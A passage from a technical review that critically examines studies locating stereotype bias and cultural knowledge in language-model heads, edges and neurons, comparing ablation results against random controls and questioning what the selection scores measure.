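The evidence that the heads are dormant during step-by-step reasoning is weaker. In a preliminary test on Qwen, zeroing the suspected heads changed the unfairness score by up to 18 in direct answers and up to 60 in step-by-step ones. Zeroing heads associated with fair answers changed it by at most 2 and 7, respectively. If the suspected heads were dormant during reasoning, zeroing them should have changed the score less in step-by-step answers than in direct ones. The test also recorded only the size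 of each change, not its direction. Han and colleagues describe both changes as increases in unfairness, but removing a source of bias should reduce unfairness.

Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *BiasGym*, studied stereotypes about nationalities, such as the claim that people from some country are reckless drivers. Because models express these stereotypes inconsistently, Islam and colleagues first planted one. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary to stand for an invented country, and trained only that token on 500 short paragraphs that expressed the stereotype. They then asked pairs of questions, such as what people from the invented country, or from Switzerland, are considered to be on the road. If $u_b$ and $u_n$ are the output vectors for the first tokens of the biased and the neutral answer, a head's score is

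$$(u_b-u_n)\cdot o_h$$

where $o_h$ is what the head adds to the residual stream. This is the head's own term in the log-odds, without its effect on later layers.

To test the heads on real countries, Islam and colleagues zeroed them and had another language model rate the resulting texts from 0 (no stereotype) to 3 (highly stereotypical). The table shows the average ratings after they zeroed either 12 heads found only through the planted token or 12 random heads.

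| Model | Intact | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.49 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.34 | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.15 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.12 | 1.03 | 0.82 |

Removing random heads also made the texts less stereotypical. In Llama-3.1-8B, this had more than three-quarters of the effect of removing the selected heads. After subtracting the effect of removing random heads, the selected heads account for 5% to 21% of the original rating. That is about as much as the binding heads contributed to the pairing effect, although the two measures are too different to compare closely.

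The complete method lowers the ratings much further, for instance from 1.49 to 0.73 in Llama-3.1-8B. But it includes a prompt that warns the model against stereotypes, and the prompt alone lowers the rating to 0.83.

Islam and colleagues conclude that localised, reusable heads form a "bias circuit". Their best evidence is a transfer test in Llama-3.2-3B. They copied the activations of 30 heads from prompts with the invented country into the ordinary model, and its rating rose from 1.34 to 1.82. The model with the planted stereotype scored 2.00, so copying the 30 heads reproduced about 73% of the difference. This shows that a fairly small set of heads can transmit a stereotype trained into a token, but not that the model's own stereotypes depend on the same heads to the same extent.

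Another of the researchers' results suggests that the bias is spread across many heads. When they combined heads to suppress stereotypes that the method had not been trained on, ratings in Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B kept falling as they removed more heads, so they removed up to 180, which is more than a sixth of Mistral-7B's heads.

### Components that encode a stereotype without producing it

A component can carry information about a stereotype that the model barely uses. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) found a large gap between how much stereotype information components carry and how much of it the model uses, in both GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B.

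The sentences came from StereoSet, a benchmark that pairs stereotypes with their opposites. After a sentence about Ethiopia, for example, one continuation calls the people thin and good at distance running, and the other calls them fat and unathletic. D'Souza trained a small classifier, or probe, to identify which sentence was the stereotype from the outputs of a model's attention heads. It was right about 73% of the time for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. D'Souza then estimated how much each coordinate of those outputs contributed to the probe's accuracy. The study calls these coordinates neurons, though they lie outside the MLP blocks. Blanking about 5% of them reduced the probe's accuracy to chance.

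Zeroing the most important units inside the models barely changed the models' preferences. Llama gave the stereotypical sentence a higher probability than its opposite in 58.2% of cases before the intervention and 57.7% after. In GPT-2, the rate fell from 56.0% to 55.9%. Taking 50% as neutral, the intervention removed about 7% of the preference in Llama and 2% in GPT-2.

D'Souza attributes this to redundancy, since the residual stream can carry the same signal past the ablated units and later heads can retrieve it from earlier positions. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned which words tend to appear in stereotypes, since a probe that saw only GPT-2's word embeddings, before any layer had processed them, was also right 73% of the time. If so, the units the probe relied on may have little to do with the model's choice between the sentences.

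D'Souza also searched GPT-2 for units that respond far more strongly to stereotypes than to other sentences. Some were hundreds of thousands of times as active on stereotypes. But zeroing the top 100 of each type one by one changed the likelihood of the stereotype by 0.03% or less on average, and made the stereotype more likely in 41% to 51% of cases. A ratio can be this large because the activation in the denominator is close to zero, so it is weak evidence of a unit's importance.

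### Different connections for the same bias

Chandna and colleagues studied edges, which in their study are connections from one component's output to another's input, such as from an MLP block in layer 10 to a head in layer 11. They estimated each edge's importance from gradients and the change in activation when they replaced a nationality in the prompt with another word.

They describe bias in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2 as highly localised, but their results don't meet the definition of "localised" used for the other experiments. Reducing their bias score by 90% required about 40% of the edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, and 60% in GPT-2 Large. In Llama-2, important edges were most common in 14 of the 32 layers, the first 12 and the last two.

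The important edges also depended on the wording. "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so" mean nearly the same, but their top edges barely overlapped. The top edges for gender bias were more consistent, overlapping substantially between a sentence about a doctor's mistake and one about a doctor's miracle. Nationality and gender bias shared almost no top edges, so finding the components behind one bias does little to help find those behind another.

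In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to study bias between "us" and "them". Each of their 660 prompts assigns the model one of 165 identities, including Americans, Indians and Chinese people, and gives it the start of a sentence to continue, as in "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B all wrote more positive 30-token continuations about "we" than about "they".

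Prama and colleagues tested how few edges would suffice by keeping only the 30 highest-ranked edges and ablating the rest. They interpret the result as recovering a substantial part of the bias score. If the reduced networks scored below the full ones, as seems likely, the reported differences imply that the 30 edges preserved between 14% and 39% of the score. That is a large share for so few edges, since each Llama model has more than half a million, but it leaves most of the score unexplained.

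It's also unclear how much of that score is bias. In their main analysis, Prama and colleagues replaced the identity with "abc" and left the word "we" in place. So the edges they found carry the identity word's effect on how positive the next word is, which may differ from what distinguishes "us" from "them".

Further training replaced nearly all of these edges in some models but few in GPT-2 Small. After Prama and colleagues trained the models on the works of Shakespeare, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its top 300 edges for positivity about "we", but Llama-2 kept only 2%. After training intended to reduce the bias, GPT-2 Small kept 98% and Llama-3 kept none. Part of this turnover could come from the cut-off. If thousands of edges have similar scores, the top 300 were never a distinct group, and a slight change in the weights can replace most of them without much change in how the network works.

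### Less bias or less language

Prama and colleagues patched the top 1% of edges with activations from the altered prompts, and did the same to an equal number of random edges. In Llama-3, the bias score fell by 35.6% with the top edges and 9.9% with the random ones. In GPT-2 Small, it fell by only 3.2% and 1.6%, respectively. Patching ten times as many edges in Llama-3 lowered the bias score no more than patching the top 1% did.

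The intervention also destroyed the models' ability to predict text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Patching the top 1% of edges in Llama-3 raised its perplexity on Wikipedia articles by about 101,000. Its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so its predictions were little better than picking tokens at random. A model in that state will favour positive words less, almost certainly because it can no longer predict text rather than because it has lost a bias.

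Prama and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction in bias isn't selective, and infer that the pathways behind the bias are entangled with general language processing. However, patching random edges did about as much damage to Llama-3's other abilities and raised its perplexity three times as much. The damage seems to come from patching thousands of edges at once, wherever they are, so it is weak evidence that the bias in particular shares components with other abilities.

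The smaller interventions in Chandna and colleagues' study are more informative about whether corrupting edges damages other abilities. In GPT-2 Small, corrupting 400 edges reduced nationality bias by 36% for the first phrasing, but it also reduced performance by 23% on judging grammar and 20% on recognising names. In Llama-2, corrupting 3,000 edges reduced the bias by 35% for the second phrasing and changed both scores by only 0.01%, but it reduced the bias by just 9% for the first phrasing. So corrupting edges doesn't always damage these abilities, though a favourable result for one phrasing may not hold for another.

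### What a head's score responds to

All these methods assume that the score used to pick the components measures bias. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) tested that assumption for the DiffHeads design on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The models behaved much as Han and colleagues had reported. Among the answers Alam could classify, Qwen committed to one of the two groups in 80% of direct answers and 22.5% of step-by-step ones. Llama did so in 78% and 17%. Alam counted answers that committed to a group as unfair, and answers that declined or hedged as fair.

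Alam then scored each head $h$ by

$$S_h=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\max\bigl(0,\;o_{h,r}\cdot \bar v\bigr)^2$$

where $R$ is the set of tokens in the answer, $o_{h,r}$ is what the head adds to the residual stream at token $r$, and $\bar v$ is a direction computed from the answer's opening tokens. Comparing the average score for unfair answers with the average for fair ones gives a map of which heads are more involved in unfair answers. Ten heads in each model ranked in the top 20 for unfair answers but not for fair ones.

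Alam used the same scores to make a second map, which compared long answers with short ones and ignored fairness. The two maps had a correlation of −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. Heads that seemed to promote bias were mostly those that were less active in long answers, because naming a group takes a few words and declining to name one usually takes a paragraph. Four other checks also suggested that the first map reflected answer length.

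All of that evidence was correlational, so Alam ran an experiment to separate length from fairness. Alam kept the ten heads fixed and gave Qwen the same 60 questions with four instructions: answer directly, think step by step, explain the choice in detail, or answer in one short sentence. This produced long unfair answers and short fair ones, which the original data had lacked.

Across all the answers, length still seemed to matter, with a correlation of −0.758 between length and the heads' score. Within each instruction, the correlation was weaker or reversed, at −0.68 for direct answers, −0.28 for detailed ones, −0.03 for short ones and +0.22 for step-by-step ones. Among the short answers, which averaged ten tokens, length explained about 1% of the variance in the score. Alam had predicted that length would explain the score, but rejected the idea on this evidence.

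The instruction explained 64% of the variance, more than length and fairness did together (52%). Length can't be the reason, because after adjustment for length and fairness, scores were raised for both the shortest and the longest answers but lowered for the detailed answers in between. The four instructions differ in wording, position and requested format, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences affected the heads.

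Within a single instruction, the score did follow the fairness label, with a correlation of about 0.7 among the short answers. This doesn't by itself show that the heads carry bias, because the label also depends on whether an answer mentions a group. An answer counts as unfair when it names one group as the more trustworthy, whereas a short refusal, such as a reply that the trait doesn't depend on gender, usually mentions neither group. The label and the mention of a group agreed in 59 of the 60 short answers, with a correlation of 0.95 ($\varphi$, a measure for two yes-or-no variables). Length and the mention of a group together explained 53% of the variance in the score, nearly as much as the 55% explained by length and the fairness label.

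A head that biases the model toward men over women and a head that helps the model produce the word "men" would get nearly the same score. More data of the same kind wouldn't separate them. Researchers would need different questions or a different way of recording the answer, such as comparing the probabilities of two fixed options that each name a group.

The audit also looked for the late-layer concentration that Han and colleagues had proposed. By Alam's main method, the last four layers accounted for about 7% of the selectivity for unfair answers in each model. If the selectivity were spread evenly across layers, they would account for 14% in Qwen and 12.5% in Llama.

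### What happened when the audit removed the heads

Even if a score doesn't measure bias, the heads it selects could still produce bias. Alam tested this on 80 new questions. The intact models gave unfair answers 76% (Qwen) and 71% (Llama) of the time. Han and colleagues don't fully specify the direction $\bar v$, so Alam tried two versions. In Qwen, the two versions selected sets with only two of ten heads in common.

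| Model and version of $\bar v$ | Change in unfair answers (percentage points) | Answers that could not be classified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, final layer | +1.3 | 0 of 80 |
| Qwen, each head's own layer | +11.1 | 1 of 80 |
| Llama, each head's own layer | +8.6 | 7 of 80 |
| Llama, final layer | −12.7 | 25 of 80 |

The only apparent improvement came from a damaged model. In the last row, 31% of the answers were unclassifiable, so Alam excluded the result. Of the remaining 55 answers, 32 were unfair. Counting the unclassifiable answers as fair would have given an unfairness rate of 40%. Removing the selected heads did not reduce unfair answers in any of the valid tests. Removing a contrasting set of heads did reliably change another behaviour, so the set-up could detect effects.

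Alam also removed ten random sets of heads from the same layers in each model. Among the sets whose removal didn't break too many answers, the unfairness rate ranged from 64% to 100% in Qwen and from 60% to 89% in Llama. An experimenter who tried only one random set could therefore have found that random removal makes a model much fairer or much less fair, and almost any selected set could have looked good or bad by comparison.

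Changing the prompt had a far larger effect than removing heads. In another test, Qwen gave unfair answers 97% of the time with the role-play instructions Alam used to provoke a choice, and 18% of the time without them.

Alam's results don't fully refute Han and colleagues' findings. Alam used 60 questions to find the heads, while Han and colleagues used 2,516. The scores were highly consistent between halves of the data, though, so the small number of questions is a less likely explanation for the failure. The audit also ran both models with weights compressed to 4 bits, which may change what individual heads do. It classified answers by rules instead of asking a language model, and those rules matched Alam's own labels on 87% of a sample. Alam had to guess at parts of the method that Han and colleagues described ambiguously, including the number of heads to select. A third version of the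 method might pick heads that work.

### Which findings the audit affects

Alam's direct test of the DiffHeads design considerably weakens the DiffHeads interpretation. Han and colleagues may well have reduced unfair answers, but the way they selected the heads gives no good reason to call those heads a source of bias.

The implications are less direct for Islam and colleagues, who compared questions that differed only in the country. Answer length and instruction wording therefore can't explain their scores. But Alam argues that matched designs can still fail to separate a bias from the word that expresses it. A head that promotes "aggressive" in any context would score highly even if it had nothing to do with nationality.

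In Llama-3.1-8B, the selected and random heads differed by only 0.08 on a scale of 0 to 3, and the random controls vary so widely that a different draw might erase this difference. Incoherent text could also have lowered the ratings, since a judge would find no stereotype in it. Islam and colleagues checked the models' general ability on exam questions, where accuracy fell by at most five percentage points. However, Alam found that no study of this kind had measured the quality of the texts in its own bias test.

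The evidence about Llama's eight norm-reading heads is less vulnerable to this last problem, because a broken model would be unlikely to recommend the right custom for a given country more often.

Floro and Benedetto's binding study avoids most of the audit's objections. It used matched prompts and fixed options, so there was no generated text that could vary in length, break down or need a judge. The random controls hardly varied. Blocking one link also disturbs a model much less than zeroing whole heads.

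In a matched prompt, the person with the tie to the item is also the one a model with this preference would choose, so a head that recognises the tie still looks the same as one that favours the person. Only Floro and Benedetto's direct questions about the tie help to separate the two, and in most of their models the results pointed to recognition.

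## Neurons that respond to particular cultures

A model that connects Feng Shui with the Chinese presenter must have stored that connection somewhere. Research on how transformers recall facts suggests that they store them mostly in the MLP blocks, so several groups have looked there for culture neurons, which matter more for one culture than for others. They found sets of neurons whose removal damages a model's handling of one culture far more than removing random neurons does. But the sets contain hundreds or thousands of neurons, and most of the damage is to cultural knowledge or fluency, which can change without affecting which identity the model favours.

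### How to select a culture neuron

The simplest method is to count how often a neuron is active. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, did this with texts from six cultures. For each neuron, they measured the fraction $q_m$ of tokens from culture $m$ on which its activation was above zero. They scaled the six fractions to add up to 1 and calculated their entropy:

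$$H=-\sum_m q'_m\log q'_m,\qquad q'_m=\frac{q_m}{\sum_k q_k}$$

A neuron with low entropy is active mainly for one culture. For example, a neuron that is active on 30% of Persian tokens and 2% of tokens from each of the other five cultures has an entropy of 0.96, using natural logarithms. A neuron that is equally active for all six cultures has an entropy of 1.79. Namazifard and Galke kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

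This method can't tell a neuron that responds to Persian customs from one that responds to the Persian alphabet. It also excludes neurons that are active for every culture, because their entropy is high. Namazifard and Galke report finding no such general culture neurons, but their selection rule would have discarded them.

Gradient attribution instead estimates how much a neuron contributes to a correct answer. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, gave each neuron a score for a question $x$ with correct answer $y$:

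$$s(x,y)=\max_i\; n_i\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial n_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the neuron's activation at token position $i$. The product approximates how much the probability of the correct answer would fall if the activation at that position were set to zero. If the activation is 2 and each unit adds 0.03 to the probability, the score is 0.06.

Used alone, this method would also select neurons that the model uses for any multiple-choice question, such as those that help it follow the answer format, and neurons that merely react to the country's name. It can also miss important neurons, because when the model is almost certain of an answer, small changes in activation hardly affect the answer's probability and the gradient is close to zero.

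Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, returned to counting activity but used a contrastive margin. If $P^{(1)}$ is the fraction of tokens on which a neuron is active for its top culture, and $P^{(2)}$ is the fraction for the runner-up, the score is

$$s=P^{(1)}-P^{(2)}$$

and the neuron counts only towards its top culture. A neuron that is active on 30% of tokens for Mexico, 28% for Spain and 2% elsewhere scores just 0.02, so the method would probably miss it even if both countries depended on it. It could also select a neuron that responds to a topic instead of a culture. If the Indian questions happened to include more photographs of sweets, a neuron for sweets would look Indian.

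### Removing the neurons behind cultural knowledge

Yamamoto and colleagues added two controls to gradient attribution and called the resulting method CULNIG. They took their questions from BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge about 16 cultures. For example, one question is about a common snack among preschool children in the UK, and the options are a cookie, an egg, fruit or jelly. They selected neurons using questions about food, work and sport, and tested those neurons on questions about education, family and holidays.

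To exclude neurons that only help with the format, they ran each prompt again with the answer options but without the question, and subtracted the resulting score. To exclude neurons that react to country names, they wrote reading exercises in which the answer is always a country in the passage, such as the country where a man did his internship. They then discarded the 1% of neurons that mattered most for these exercises.

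The reading control was essential in two of the six models. Switching off the neurons selected without it reduced accuracy on the exercises from 100% to 0% in Llama-3.1-8B and to 0.1% in Microsoft's phi-4. With the control, accuracy stayed at 96% and 100%, respectively. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so scores near zero suggest that the models had stopped giving valid answers. Some of the neurons discarded by the control probably do something more basic than react to country names.

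The table shows accuracy on the BLEnD test questions and on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of general commonsense questions.

| Model | Neurons removed | BLEnD, intact | BLEnD, random removed | BLEnD, selected removed | Commonsense, intact | Commonsense, selected removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,087 | 64.2% | 63.6% | 37.9% | 79.7% | 75.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14,273 | 61.4% | 62.2% | 40.0% | 80.9% | 79.3% |
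| Qwen3-14B | 7,340 | 66.0% | 65.5% | 35.8% | 81.8% | 75.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,268 | 60.2% | 57.8% | 32.2% | 76.7% | 52.0% |
| phi-4 | 7,447 | 63.9% | 63.3% | 35.1% | 80.4% | 70.6% |
| Falcon3-10B | 9,282 | 58.0% | 57.6% | 35.5% | 79.7% | 71.9% |

The largest drop on BLEnD was 30 percentage points, in Qwen. Guessing would give 25% here too, so the models lost between 59% and 80% of their above-chance accuracy when the neurons were removed. Accuracy also fell on topics that the search had not covered and on other benchmarks, including CulturalBench, where Llama's fell by 34 points.

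Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that removing neurons that respond to particular cultures leaves general language understanding largely unaffected. That fits the Gemma models but not Llama, whose accuracy on commonsense questions fell by 25 points, compared with 4 when random neurons were removed. They point out that some of these questions involve cultural knowledge, such as which island country is fond of ferrets, but these are unlikely to explain a drop of that size. The neurons removed from Llama evidently include many that are not specific to culture.

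The results for values were also mixed. When the models predicted how people from a given country had answered the World Values Survey, removing the neurons lowered Gemma 3 12B's score from 64.1 to 58.5 (chance is about 50). The scores of phi-4 and Falcon rose slightly.

### Whether eight thousand neurons are a few

The neurons that Yamamoto and colleagues removed make up less than 1% of each model's total. In Gemma 3 12B, they removed 8,087 out of 1,130,496, or 0.7%, counting some coordinates inside the attention heads as neurons. This percentage is mostly a result of the researchers' choice to select the top 1% of MLP neurons and 0.2% of those in the attention heads. A better argument for a small set is that removing more neurons made little difference. Doubling the MLP cut-off increased the set to 15,426 neurons but lowered accuracy on BLEnD by only another 1.5 points. Accuracy on commonsense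 questions fell by another 3.1 points, so the additional neurons were no more important for culture than for other questions.

Cultural knowledge in Gemma 3 12B is localised in the sense that it involves a small share of the network. But that share is still eight thousand neurons, compared with three binding heads, and they are spread over many layers. The seven MLP blocks with the most of these neurons contain 48% of them.

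No single question is likely to depend on all 8,087 neurons. Yamamoto and colleagues examined the highest-scoring neuron on questions for which Gemma gave the correct answer a probability above one half. The neuron contributed positively to only 29% of these questions, and those where it mattered most covered various countries and topics. Whether such a neuron has a single meaning is a separate question. The pattern fits Li and Subramani's finding that the important neurons differ from prompt to prompt, and it suggests that the set is more a store of many facts than a circuit for one behaviour.

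Some evidence also suggests that parts of the set can substitute for each other. Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the search using questions about etiquette, and 1,347 neurons appeared in both sets. Removing only these lowered Gemma's accuracy on BLEnD by 9.0 points, and removing only the other 6,740 lowered it by 12.8. Removing both groups lowered it by 26.3, more than the two separate drops combined. Substitution would explain the difference, but it's also possible that each removal pushes the model slightly towards a wrong answer, and that some answers change only when the two are combined.

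### Damage to related cultures

To find neurons for individual countries, Yamamoto and colleagues compared a neuron's score $s_c$ for country $c$ with its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over all 16 cultures:

$$z=\frac{s_c-\mu}{\sigma}$$

They removed neurons with a $z$ below 0.5, a lenient threshold. If the scores were normally distributed, about five of the 16 cultures would pass it for any given neuron, so a neuron can easily count as specific to several countries. The sets for eight countries contained between 2,101 and 3,041 neurons each in Gemma 3 12B, and between 345 and 782 in Llama.

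Removing a country's neurons usually reduced accuracy most on questions about that country. The researchers ranked the 16 cultures by how much accuracy each lost, with 1 for the largest loss, and averaged the ranks over the six models. After they removed Mexico's neurons, Mexico's average rank was 1.17 and Spain's was 3.83. After they removed Indonesia's neurons, Indonesia's average rank was 1.17, and West Java, one of its provinces, averaged 2.00. They conclude that historically or geographically related cultures share neurons.

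The evidence for this is uneven. Spain was also the second most affected culture when the neurons for China were removed, with a rank of 3.67. Its average rank across the other seven countries' neurons was 5.8, whereas a typical culture would rank about 9. Questions about Spain seem easy to disrupt, which accounts for part of its apparent link with Mexico. Removing the neurons for the UK affected other European countries more than the rest of the world, with average ranks of 5.4 and 9.5. But removing the neurons for Indonesia affected the rest of Asia about as much as other regions, with an average rank of about 9.0 for each, even with West Java included in Asia.

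### Culture or language

CULNIG selected its neurons using only English questions, so they can't simply be neurons that respond to a particular language. In Namazifard and Galke's study, culture and language varied together, because the six cultures in their dataset, MUREL, correspond to six languages: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. MUREL contains 85.2 million tokens from 69 sources, including proverbs, fairy tales, slang and survey answers.

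To separate culture from language, Namazifard and Galke ran the same entropy selection on Wikipedia articles in the six languages and subtracted the neurons it found. On average across four models, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained, which they called pure culture neurons. They then set the activations of various groups of neurons to zero and measured how much perplexity rose on held-out MUREL texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the pure culture neurons raised perplexity about 76.3% as much as zeroing all the culture neurons. Perplexity rose mainly on texts from the culture whose neurons were zeroed, and zeroing random neurons had almost no effect.

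Subtracting the neurons identified from Wikipedia text doesn't remove every neuron unrelated to culture. Wikipedia has few fairy tales and little slang, so a neuron that responds to informal Persian could remain. So could a neuron that fell just outside the 1% cut-off for language. Measuring with perplexity makes the problem worse, because a model that has become worse at Persian grammar will also be worse at predicting Persian proverbs.

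Yamamoto and colleagues tried to replicate the result in Gemma 3 12B. They were left with only 60 pure neurons for Danish and 80 for German, and removing the pure neurons barely changed perplexity. Removing either the pure neurons or the full sets of culture neurons had little effect on the model's performance on cultural questions in English. The researchers suspect that most of the supposed culture neurons are language neurons. The replication wasn't exact, since they used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma and Namazifard and Galke had used the base version. Questions in English would also miss a neuron that supports Persian cultural knowledge only when the model is working in Persian.

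A neuron that responds to a particular culture is plausible. Ying and colleagues (2025) found in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* that models do better on cultural questions when the language of the question matches the culture. They called this effect Cultural-Linguistic Synergy and looked for neurons that were most active when the two matched. But the earlier BLEnD paper found that the effect doesn't always appear for languages with little training data, perhaps because the models know those languages too poorly to benefit.

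Separating the effects of language and culture requires asking about each culture in several languages. In *Language over Content*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 2B the same 50 questions about seven countries in all seven countries' languages, treating American and British English as separate languages. For each combination, they traced which features contributed to the answer and how strongly those features influenced one another. They then measured how much the traces overlapped, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

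Shared language affected the overlap between traces much more than shared country did. In American English, the traces for questions about the United States and the United Kingdom had an overlap of 0.56. For questions about the United States, the traces in American English and Spanish had an overlap of 0.02. Changing the country but not the language gave overlaps between 0.04 and 0.60, while switching between clearly different languages gave at most 0.03.

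The two Koreas were an exception. Questions about North and South Korea had an overlap of 0.57 when asked in European Spanish but only 0.10 when asked in South Korean. Questions about the same country asked in North Korean and in South Korean had overlaps of 0.06 to 0.38, compared with 0.89 to 0.97 for American and British English. Cho and colleagues do not know why.

The wording of Cho and colleagues' prompts favours their main result. A sentence about the most famous football player in the UK shares nearly every word with the same sentence about the United States, but almost none with its Spanish translation. Features that respond to individual words would therefore overlap much more between prompts in the same language than between translations, even if the model retrieved the player's name in the same way each time. They also didn't remove any features, so they can't show which differences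 affect the answer.

Yamamoto and colleagues removed the neurons they had found with English questions, then tested the model on short-answer questions in each culture's own language. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell from 51.1% to 42.8%, compared with 49.1% after they removed random neurons. This suggests that at least some of the neurons support cultural knowledge in more than one language.

### Photographs and the disagreement over layers

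Zhao and colleagues tested three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on questions about 25 cultural groups. All the questions were in English, and photographs supplied much of the cultural content. In one question, the model had to identify tilgul, an Indian sweet made of sesame and jaggery. For each group, the researchers removed the 1% of MLP neurons with the largest contrastive margins.

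| Model | Change in accuracy, same group | Change in accuracy, other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −5.5 points | −0.6 points |
| Pangea-7B | −4.3 points | −0.7 points |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −1.4 points | −0.6 points |

The neurons are selective in the first two models, though the effects are small. With about 200 test questions per group, a loss of 5.5 points means about 11 more wrong answers. Entropy selection was much worse at finding selective neurons. Removing the neurons it selected in LLaVA lowered accuracy by 4.4 points for both the target group and the others, and in Qwen accuracy rose slightly.

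The studies found culture neurons in different layers. Yamamoto and colleagues found most of theirs in shallow to middle MLP blocks, with the largest numbers in layers 7 to 14 of the 48 in Gemma 3 12B. Namazifard and Galke found theirs mainly in the upper layers. Zhao and colleagues say in their introduction that the neurons are concentrated in the middle to late layers, but their detailed results for Qwen show clusters in layer 0 and layers 6 to 8 of 28. The margin method selected neurons more evenly across the middle and late layers than the other methods did.

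Differences between models don't explain the disagreement. When Yamamoto and colleagues ran both methods on Gemma 3 12B, the entropy method selected Chinese neurons mainly in deeper layers, while their own method selected them in shallower layers.

Averaging over tokens may be part of the explanation. Few words in a text are culturally distinctive, but entropy selection counts every token equally. CULNIG instead uses each neuron's highest score at any position. When Yamamoto and colleagues replaced the highest score with the average over positions, the selected neurons shifted to the shallowest and deepest layers. Removing them lowered accuracy on BLEnD by only 4.7 points, compared with 26.3 for the neurons selected by highest score.

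Another explanation is that upper-layer neurons active for Persian texts may simply be helping to produce Persian words. Other research suggests that multilingual models convert different languages into a shared representation in early layers, process it in the middle layers, and convert the result back into a particular language near the end. The Qwen results fit this account, because Zhao and colleagues also counted activity over all tokens, but used only English and found few neurons in the deeper layers. Image tokens make that comparison imperfect, so running entropy selection on BLEnD's English questions would be a cleaner test.

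Removing neurons in the shallow to middle layers has by far the largest effect on correct answers to cultural questions, which suggests that cultural knowledge depends mainly on those layers. Yamamoto and colleagues found some further support when they fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on two language tasks unrelated to culture. At a moderate learning rate, updating the MLP blocks with the most culture neurons reduced the model's scores on cultural questions, while updating parts with no culture neurons had little effect. But those parts were mostly attention blocks and very late layers, so the number of culture neurons was not the only difference.

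### Guessing an identity from indirect cues

All these tests measure whether a model still answers factual questions about a culture correctly or predicts its texts well. They don't test which cultural identity the model favours, so they can't show where that preference comes from.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, came a little closer by making models choose between identities. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B sentences from clinical notes that mentioned a patient's language or country but not their race, and had the models classify each patient as White, Black or African American, or Asian. Llama classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Russian was the most common language among the White patients, so the model may have been treating Russia as part of Asia. A model can misclassify patients in this way without having any preference for Asian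 people.

The researchers trained linear probes to recognise each group, using either explicit statements of race or indirect cues. They searched the last four MLP blocks for neurons whose output vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe, and kept those that promoted words associated with the group. They call neurons found with explicit statements "direct" and those found with indirect cues "indirect".

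The researchers multiplied these neurons' positive activations by −5 and their negative ones by 5, rather than setting them all to zero, so that every neuron pushed away from its group. Doing this to the direct neurons eliminated the most common error in all three models. Of the patients previously misclassified in this way, Qwen now classified 100% correctly, Llama about 80% and Mistral 75%, although Qwen had only 27 such cases and Mistral 16. Doing it to the indirect neurons left some of the original errors. Stronger interventions damaged the answers. At a factor of 20, Qwen gave responses outside the three options 63% of the time.

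Hu and colleagues conclude that racial and ethnic concepts are distributed across many units, and that changing a few neurons can't fully control the bias. However, they searched only the last four blocks, so the remaining errors could come from a small set of neurons in earlier blocks.

Eliminating an error also doesn't show that the direct neurons caused it. When Llama misclassified White patients as Asian, the activation of its direct neurons for "Asian" averaged −0.59. On average, they were already making the wrong answer less likely, and the intervention strengthened that effect. In Qwen, the corresponding neurons averaged +5.85 when the model misclassified White patients as Asian and +6.04 when it classified them correctly, so they don't explain which patients it got wrong. The experiment shows that these neurons can change the answer, but gives little evidence that they normally determine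 it.

### Neurons selected for a choice between groups

Scoring neurons by how much they widen the gap between two answers is a more direct way to look for a preference. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, compared this approach with entropy selection in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 3 4B and Olmo-3-7B. They used sentences with a missing word, such as one that says some group is always too sensitive. If $d_1$ is the more stereotypical completion ("women") and $d_2$ the less stereotypical one ("men"), the score of a neuron with activation $w$ is

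$$\text{IG}^2(w)=\frac{w}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\Bigl[P\bigl(d_1\mid \tfrac{k}{m}w\bigr)-P\bigl(d_2\mid \tfrac{k}{m}w\bigr)\Bigr]$$

This method raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in $m$ steps and adds up the estimated changes in the gap between the two answers' probabilities. A neuron that makes both answers more likely by the same amount scores zero, so the method excludes many neurons that only help the model answer.

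Gamboa and colleagues then tested the neurons on a different task. Each question described two people from different groups without enough information to say which of them had done something, so the correct answer was that it was unknown. The questions covered seven kinds of bias, including nationality, gender and religion, in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. The bias score was

$$s=(1-\text{accuracy})\left(2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{named}}}-1\right)$$

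where $n_{\text{named}}$ is the number of answers that named one of the two people and $n_{\text{biased}}$ is the number that named the stereotyped one. The table shows the score before and after they set the selected neurons to zero. The last two columns give accuracy on general knowledge tests before and after they removed the neurons selected by the gap score.

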